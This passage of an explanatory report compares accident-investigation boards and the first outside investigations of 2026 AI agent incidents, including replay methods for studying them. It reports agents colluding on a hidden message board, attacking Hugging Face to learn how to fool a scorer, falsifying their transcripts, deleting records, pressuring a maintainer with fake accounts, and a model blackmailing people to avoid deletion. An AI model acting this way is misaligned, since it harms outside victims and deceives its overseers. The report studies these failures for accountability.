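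In *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024), a table matching its plans to the board's recommendations, Microsoft committed to keeping all security logs for at least two years and giving customers access to six months of the relevant ones. *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the company's effort so far was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months.

The board deserves only part of the credit, because Microsoft had started this programme in November 2023, several months before the report, and expanded it afterwards. The hack had also badly embarrassed the company in front of its largest customers. Still, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the report for Nadella's directive. Greene helped to create the board and later served on it, which may have biased this judgement, but the timing of the directive supports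 it.

The effect of the changes is harder to judge. Outside experts thought the first progress report showed important changes but that more work remained, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. Chambers, in *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*, describes another progress report from November 2025, but Microsoft wrote both reports. The NTSB would have graded the company's replies and followed up, but the CSRB had no members left to do this by the time most of Microsoft's work was under way.

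#### Dismissal

The board's fourth case was Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. The review was still going on when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. A memo from the acting secretary of homeland security immediately ended all memberships of several of the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo's stated reason, "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals stopped the Salt Typhoon investigation, though that may not have been the aim, since the memo did not single out the board.

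The board was already having trouble with the case. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies deal with hacks, also managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk. Telephone companies worried that whatever they told CISA during the emergency would reach the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent months assuring them that it would not. Some companies were more comfortable talking to law enforcement or intelligence agencies. Greene thinks the designers' biggest mistake was perhaps failing to separate the board clearly from CISA.

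Greene also argues that a review should wait until an incident is over, because starting sooner distracts the people trying to contain the damage. This is sensible for most hacks, but an intrusion can last for years, and evidence may disappear in the meantime. An order to preserve evidence, like the one that binds airlines, would allow the review to wait.

#### Attempts to revive it

Trump left Biden's executive order in force, so the administration could have revived the board just by appointing new members. Four Democratic senators asked for this in May 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). The administration had not done so by September 2025.

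In 2026, after AI agents had hacked real organisations, members of Congress began proposing replacements for the CSRB. A bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic specialists. The board's five members would need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The board could also examine near misses and gaps in regulation. These provisions would correct most of the CSRB's weaknesses, although the new board would still have to coordinate with the commerce secretary.

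In November, members of both parties backed another bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Bipartisan support should improve its chances.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has a much stronger legal basis. Congress modeled it on the NTSB and created it in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 because existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents well enough. The law provides for five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. But the law did not guarantee funding, and the board did not open until 1998.

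The US Chemical Safety Board is very small, with a budget of about $14 million a year and fewer than 50 staff, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations. In the early 2020s, the board reported that it had closed more than four-fifths of them, including some that the recipients refused.

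#### Backlog and leadership

Much of the damage to the board came from within. In 2013 the inspector general who audits it criticised it for slow investigations. A House committee then accused the board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, of mismanagement and of retaliating against whistleblowers. He resigned in 2015 under pressure from the White House.

Vacancies later weakened the board. From May 2020 until early 2022, Katherine Lemos was its only member and voted alone on its reports. Investigators left, and the board fell behind on about 20 investigations. Lemos resigned in July 2022, and the board cleared the backlog by the end of 2023 under a new chair, Steve Owens.

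A board that is years late with its reports gives its opponents a good argument for closing it, even when the delay is partly the fault of a president and Senate who did not fill its seats.

#### Proposals to close it

Trump first proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board in 2017. A president can't disband it alone (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025), so the administration asked Congress to stop funding it. By January 2026 the White House had made this request in five budgets, and Congress had refused every time (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*).

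Congress's most recent refusal was less certain than the final votes suggest. The House at first allocated the board only $8.2 million, and the Senate $14.4 million. The final bill gave it $14 million and passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports that Congress also limited the board to three senior career executives, as in previous years.

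The administration then proposed closing the board again. It did so before a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, in May 2026, as Ludwig (2026) notes in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*. A leak in West Virginia had killed two workers the month before. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, has long supported the board. Chemical accidents happen in particular places, and politicians from those places want somebody to investigate them. The CSRB had no such local supporters.

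The money Congress approved in January ran until 30 September 2026, but the board was still working in late November. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), the board repeated a warning that plants need equipment to shut off a leak from a safe distance. Its recommendations on this equipment to two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had been open for more than two years.

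### Departures from the NTSB

Even at the NTSB, President Trump removed board members Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in May 2025 and Todd Inman, a Republican, in March 2026. The law allows a president to remove members for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the administration has argued in court that Congress can't restrict a president's power to remove such officials.

The vice chairman, Michael Graham, then announced that he would retire on 2 October 2026, although the Senate had confirmed him in May for a term running through 2030. Neither the NTSB (2026) nor Graham gave a reason for the timing. One new member had joined in March, so Graham's departure would leave three of the five seats filled unless another member joined first. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, notes that three is also the quorum. With only two members, the board could not vote on a probable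 cause.

The removals have so far shown little sign of making the board timid, judging by its grades for the FAA after the Reagan National collision. The effect may be harder to see in a case where the White House itself has something to lose.

The president can remove enough members to disable a board that only Congress can abolish. Shortly after dismissing the CSRB, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had created on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and left it without a quorum. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that this deprived Congress of information it needs to oversee the government. A lower quorum would make a board harder to disable this way, but it could also leave the board operating with a single member, as the CSB once did.

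### Moving England's health investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines risks to patients across England, is threatened with a merger. It began in 2017 as a branch of the National Health Service and became a separate statutory body in October 2023, with powers to compel evidence and legal protection for what staff tell its investigators.

Less than two years later, a review for the government by Penny Dash, a doctor and health service manager, recommended moving its work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government accepted the recommendation in July 2025, but Parliament must change the law before the move can happen.

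Dash reasonably complained that many organisations make recommendations about patient safety, often without estimating the cost, and that a hospital can't carry out all of them. The investigators would also remain a distinct branch, and they could keep their legal protections after the move.

Staff would still have to trust those protections. A nurse might be wary of an investigator whose employer can prosecute the hospital, much as pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA. Investigators would also find it awkward to conclude that their own employer's poor inspections had contributed to a death. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation because of the same problem. The government could reduce the number of recommendations more safely by having one office set priorities among them.

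### Do these boards duplicate regulators?

The White House justified closing the CSB by saying that it "duplicates substantial capabilities" at the EPA and OSHA, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Their work does overlap somewhat. After a serious explosion, all three may interview the same workers and ask for the same records, which burdens the company and probably the workers too.

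Regulators and the CSB mostly look for different things, though. A regulator investigates whether the company broke a rule, and OSHA normally has only six months to issue a citation. The CSB does not issue citations (American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding*, 2026) and can look for causes that no rule covers. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB blamed poor planning, poor communication between operators, and deferred maintenance. The EPA could hire people to do this work, but it would then have to investigate whether its own rules were adequate. In 2026, the CSB called the EPA's plan to relax some of those rules "a significant step backwards".

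The criticism that the CSRB duplicated other work is fairly accurate for its Lapsus$ review, since private researchers had already covered the group. But the Microsoft review was not duplication, because no outside researcher could have questioned the company and its competitors in such detail.

Whether the boards are worth their cost is harder to settle. In 2024 the Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at more than $13 million when judging new rules. By that standard, the CSB would be worth its $14 million annual budget if it prevented about one death a year. Preventing damage would count too. A refinery fire in Philadelphia in 2019 destroyed property worth about $750 million, which is more than 50 years of the board's budget.

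This calculation somewhat favours the board because it leaves out what companies spend on carrying out the recommendations. It also shows only how little the board would need to achieve. Nobody has measured how many deaths it prevents each year, if any. Preventing one death a year seems a modest target for a body whose recommendations go to a whole industry, but a board that takes five years to publish a report may not meet it.

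## The first outside investigations of AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have investigated, but the US government had dismissed its members 18 months earlier. OpenAI instead invited in two researchers from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers had no legal powers and worked on terms agreed with OpenAI.

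### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

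The agents could download software from an internal repository, and some discovered they could also use it to leave each other messages. This timeline follows the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the repository asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent using the message board |
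| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the repository. A security alert leads staff to the agents, but the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | The repository crashes under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which eventually locks them out |
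| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about a break-in at OpenAI itself leads the company to discover its agents' part in the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack, on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. The staff who responded in June knew that agents were using the repository as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand this when testing resumed. NASA had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objections never reached the officials who gave final approval.

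OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 of them on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments and others volunteering for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

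The agents got into Hugging Face with login credentials that were already exposed online, then exploited flaws in the company's systems to go further. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents that broke into OpenAI on 19 July could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

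### What the agents were after

The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so the researchers could look for a motive, which is seldom possible after an air crash. They found that the trouble usually began with an impossible task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

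Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated.

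OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The evidence partly supports both accounts. The researchers used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, but their account better explains why agents that could already produce the right answer kept going.

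Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

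### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI and the researchers reached their agreement on 29 July and planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected. They asked for more and got about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

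OpenAI invited the researchers back in early August. This time they tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of these to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the researchers' evidence covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

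The company then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the researchers returned for a third visit. They now had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They did not learn until this visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a report based on a small sample the company picked. The researchers avoided this by testing their evidence and saying plainly that it was inadequate. OpenAI deserves credit for responding, since it didn't have to.

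This investigation was much smaller and faster than a major NTSB investigation. The three researchers spent six days on site, spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, and published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. They could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them.

#### The terms

The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The impossible tasks made this question important, but it was also the one most likely to shift attention from the models to the test.

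The agreement left out:

- events before 26 June and after 13 July, including the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned remedies.

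METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The credits are less worrying than a fee would have been, because METR used them to analyse the transcripts.

OpenAI's power to redact matters more. The researchers could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove anything else that was not already public. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI commented on the drafts too, and the researchers corrected mistakes and changed the emphasis and tone in places. They stated that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

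METR admits in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because a company like Boeing can't decline the next investigation.

### What each report disclosed

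OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The researchers had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | The outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before July | Describes those of 26 May and 27 June | Mostly out of scope |
| The agents' cooperation | Describes the message board and how it developed | Counts the agents and messages, and quotes many of the messages |
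| Motive for the attack | To find or steal solutions | Mainly to learn how to fool the scorer |
| Tampering with records | Found no attempt that affected the logs its graders or monitors see | Found falsified actions in about 7% of transcripts |
| Break-in at OpenAI | Describes it | Out of scope |
| Causes in training | Found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which became more common | Out of scope |
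| Remedies | Sets out a plan for security, monitoring, training and incident response | Out of scope |

The two statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to edit a log afterwards, and the researchers found no case of that either. But a log that accurately records a faked result can still mislead readers.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The outside report supplied some of this material by summarising the instructions and quoting many messages from July. Hugging Face had published its own account in July, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's. A victim with good records is a useful check on a company's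 account, and the outside researchers took some details of the attack from Hugging Face's timeline.

OpenAI's own report revealed more about the company's mistakes than the outside report did. The company disclosed that staff had let the June test continue, and conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The outside investigators had little chance to learn this because their agreement limited them mainly to the agents' behaviour.

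The Columbia board had warned against investigations that stop at the technical fault, but the agreement limited this one to that fault. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the company was left to investigate its own decision to keep the test running.

The same applies to the remedies. OpenAI says that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but METR's agreement did not cover it. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

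### Was it independent?

Critics deny that this was an independent investigation. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to only a few questions, could redact the report, and will decide whether to invite the same people again. They say the company got credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to much of it. The outside researchers also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

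The authors call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them investigate while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when their evidence proved incomplete. It also let them publish the terms, from which the critics learned about most of the restrictions.

The investigators are right that this was much better than relying on OpenAI's report alone. Their judgement can fairly be called independent, since they tested the company's evidence and published findings on the motive and the tampering that differ from the company's. But the arrangement was not independent, because OpenAI could have ended their access at any time and could redact what they wrote. No accident board would accept those terms from a company it was investigating.

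Its value as a precedent depends on what the next company does. A company with a more embarrassing incident could copy the narrow scope but skip the extra visits, or invite no outside investigators.

Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week the two reports came out, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. A subpoena can cover the internal decisions that METR's agreement excluded. But an attorney general may be building a case against the company, so employees would have more reason to be guarded than they had with METR.

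### Anthropic investigates itself, then calls in METR

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

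Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, the models did have access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
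- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected its attackers itself, but these victims might never have found out if Anthropic had not gone looking. An investigating body that waits for victims to complain would miss incidents like these.

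Anthropic revised its first diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that it blamed the faulty set-up more than the models. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

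Some of the reassuring details also changed. In July the company was reassured that the research model had stopped on its own, but when the company replayed the situation, the model usually continued. The September account added that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked.

A first account written within a week is bound to contain errors, and publishing quickly let others check their own tests. Anthropic corrected its account within six weeks, much faster than Microsoft corrected its account of how its signing key was stolen. But Anthropic's July errors mostly made its models look better, so it would be unwise to rely on a company's first diagnosis.

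The outside investigation helped even before it began. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

#### Better terms, and their limits

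By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the models involved.

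On paper, these terms are much better than OpenAI's. They allow eight weeks rather than six days, and they let the investigator look beyond the incident itself to check whether the same behaviour had appeared before. The Challenger commission found its most damaging evidence this way, in the records of earlier flights that had landed safely.

Good access does not guarantee an informative report, as METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal risk report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. The researchers behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence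 they found most informative. The company said this was confidential information that could help other AI developers.

This probably happened because the more secrets investigators see, the more a company will want to remove from their report. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose how much was missing, so readers knew they were taking those conclusions partly on trust. The NTSB is in a stronger position because it can publish even a trade secret when health and safety require it.

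### When the investigator ran the test

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The AI Incident Database lists agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI as involved. In the most serious behaviour known so far, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

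The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it was in much the same position as an airline investigating its own crash. But it held the evidence, understood the test, and had the expertise to replay the situation and find out what influenced the model. It is also independent of the companies whose models it tests, whereas METR's investigators could not be fully independent.

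But the incident could have been caused by the model's behaviour, the way the institute had set up the test, or both. Any operator has an interest in focusing on the model. An outside investigator would have found it easier to ask who approved the internet access and whether anyone had considered the people outside the institute whose software the agents might reach.

Anthropic provided a partial check. In September it said that it also planned to assess the transcripts from the institute's test, and in October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had an interest in blaming the test, so its criticism of its own model is fairly convincing. The NTSB's party system depends on similar conflicts of interest, but the NTSB has its own staff to weigh what the parties tell it. In this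 case the only investigators were the institute and Anthropic, which were both parties to the incident.

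## What evidence an AI investigation needs

Early on 12 July 2026, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment. METR's researchers had transcripts from more than a thousand agents but never found out why. They suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, which the transcripts might not show, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. An investigator needs several kinds of records because each kind covers different facts.

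### What each record can answer

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors stay the same wherever the agent works. They include the training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a malicious web page.
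- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling an agent to send its user's private files to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The agent made a cognitive error by treating the text as an instruction. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such text is a system factor. An investigator who stopped at the cognitive error would miss the other two factors, as accident investigators did when they blamed only the pilot.

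The framework concentrates on the agent and its surroundings, but investigators also need to know what the company's staff knew and decided. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists records that could show this, including approvals, the risks managers accepted, and the routes for passing warnings upwards.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published its own list of what investigators should examine, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also wants them to ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Finally, it wants them to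 look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the company's remedies would address it.

To answer these questions, investigators would have to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts or working copies of the test environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take months. OpenAI's agreement with the outside researchers covered only some of these steps.

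The table pairs each kind of evidence with the main question it helps answer. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Evidence | Question it answers | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What did the agent do, and what reasons did it write down? | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible, then tried eight times to give up |
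| Tool and network logs | What happened outside the agent's own record? | Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions on its side |
| Configuration and permissions | What could the agent reach, and what had its operator told it? | Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access, but did not say which systems were in scope |
| Model weights | Would the model do it again, and what would stop it? | An Anthropic research model that had stopped its attack usually carried on when the company ran it again |
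| Training data and reward records | Where did the behaviour come from? | Anthropic looked for a single root cause and did not find one |
| Staff decisions and earlier warnings | Who knew of the danger, and who let the work continue? | OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test go on |

Explaining the Opus 4.6 case required two of these records. The transcript shows the model trying to quit, but only the configuration shows that it couldn't because Anthropic had set up the quit command wrongly. The model then went looking for other machines and broke into one belonging to someone else.

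Training records are the hardest to use. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded it. A stronger test would be to remove some of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR calls for such experiments in the most thorough investigations, but they would be expensive for a large model.

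### Replay

After the collision near Reagan National, the NTSB simulated the flight with a receiver the airliner had not carried, but it could not rerun the flight with the same two pilots. An AI investigator can come close to doing that through replay, which means running the same model again from a recorded situation, many times or with one thing changed. Results vary between runs because models normally choose their words partly at random.

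Replaying an agent's run from a chosen moment requires the model's weights and the transcript up to that moment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, adds that the company must have saved a snapshot of the agent's files. If the agent was using live websites, nobody can return them to their earlier state, so another AI model may have to simulate them.

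#### A worked example

Suppose an agent can't finish its task, finds a password for another company's server and uses it. Its instructions included the sentence "Do not stop until you have the answer." To find out whether that sentence mattered, investigators rerun the agent from just after it found the password, 200 times with the original instructions and 200 times without the sentence.

| Version | Runs in which the agent used the password | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
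|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| Sentence removed | 50 of 200 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| Difference | 30 | 15 points | 6 to 24 points |

The interval for the difference comes from

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.09

If the sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 comparisons. Since nothing else changed, the investigators can conclude that the sentence made the break-in more likely in this situation. But the agent still used the password in a quarter of the runs without the sentence, so deleting it would not be enough to fix the problem.

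At least 30 of the 80 harmful runs would have been harmless without the sentence. If the original run was typical of the replays, there is therefore at least a three in eight chance that the real incident would not have happened without the sentence, but the investigators can't be certain of this.

With only 20 runs of each version and the same rates, the difference would be 15 points give or take 29, which is too uncertain to show whether the edit had any effect. Investigators could also be misled if they tested 20 different edits, since on average one in 20 edits with no effect will pass a 95% test by chance. All 400 runs start from one moment in one transcript, so they show little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

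Researchers have found larger effects than this in real models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Hopman and colleagues, who studied a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

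### What the replays of 2026 found

Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic's researchers replayed that attack with different pieces of information added.

| Information added | Model only read data | Model went further, for example by changing data or scanning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
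| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the target was an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already treated the target as real, so more proof of that changed little. Whether it had permission did matter, and it had hardly considered that in the original run.

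Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package, behaved differently. In replays starting just before it committed to that plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

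A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A warning at the start of a task that lasts many hours may therefore do little good.

The most useful result came from replaying the research model's run. When replayed from the point where it had originally called off its attack, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic went back to the moment the model discovered that its assigned target had shut down, and offered it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always accepted within four turns. Impossible tasks also triggered the problems at OpenAI, so giving models a way to abandon them looks like an easy precaution.

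These rates are less exact than they look. Most of the replays began partway through a transcript, so the model's input already included its earlier bad behaviour. In the longer replays, another model simulated the outside systems, and AI graders classified the results. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between versions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict about both versions.

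In the UK AI Security Institute's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the simulation, too, the model often claimed without good reason that its targets were simulated people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results, so fixing Mythos 5 alone would not be enough.

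Both teams faced a problem that crash investigators don't have. A replay is a simulation, so a model that calls it one is correct. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure they would do the same on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 made the same claim during a real attack.

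### What spoiled the evidence at OpenAI

The outside researchers at OpenAI could not replay the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it left the researchers with no way to test their main conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated scorer. They could have tested it directly with a replay in which the agents learned that no scorer would read their transcripts.

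OpenAI had also erased some earlier evidence. When it replaced its compromised software repository on 6 July, it lost the messages on the old one. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI was right to replace the repository, but it could have copied the old one first.

The surviving records were not fully reliable either. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that misreported what an agent had done. The entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the search missed at least one known case, and more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Many transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, partly because workspace resets had wiped it. None gave the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times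 that OpenAI retrieved.

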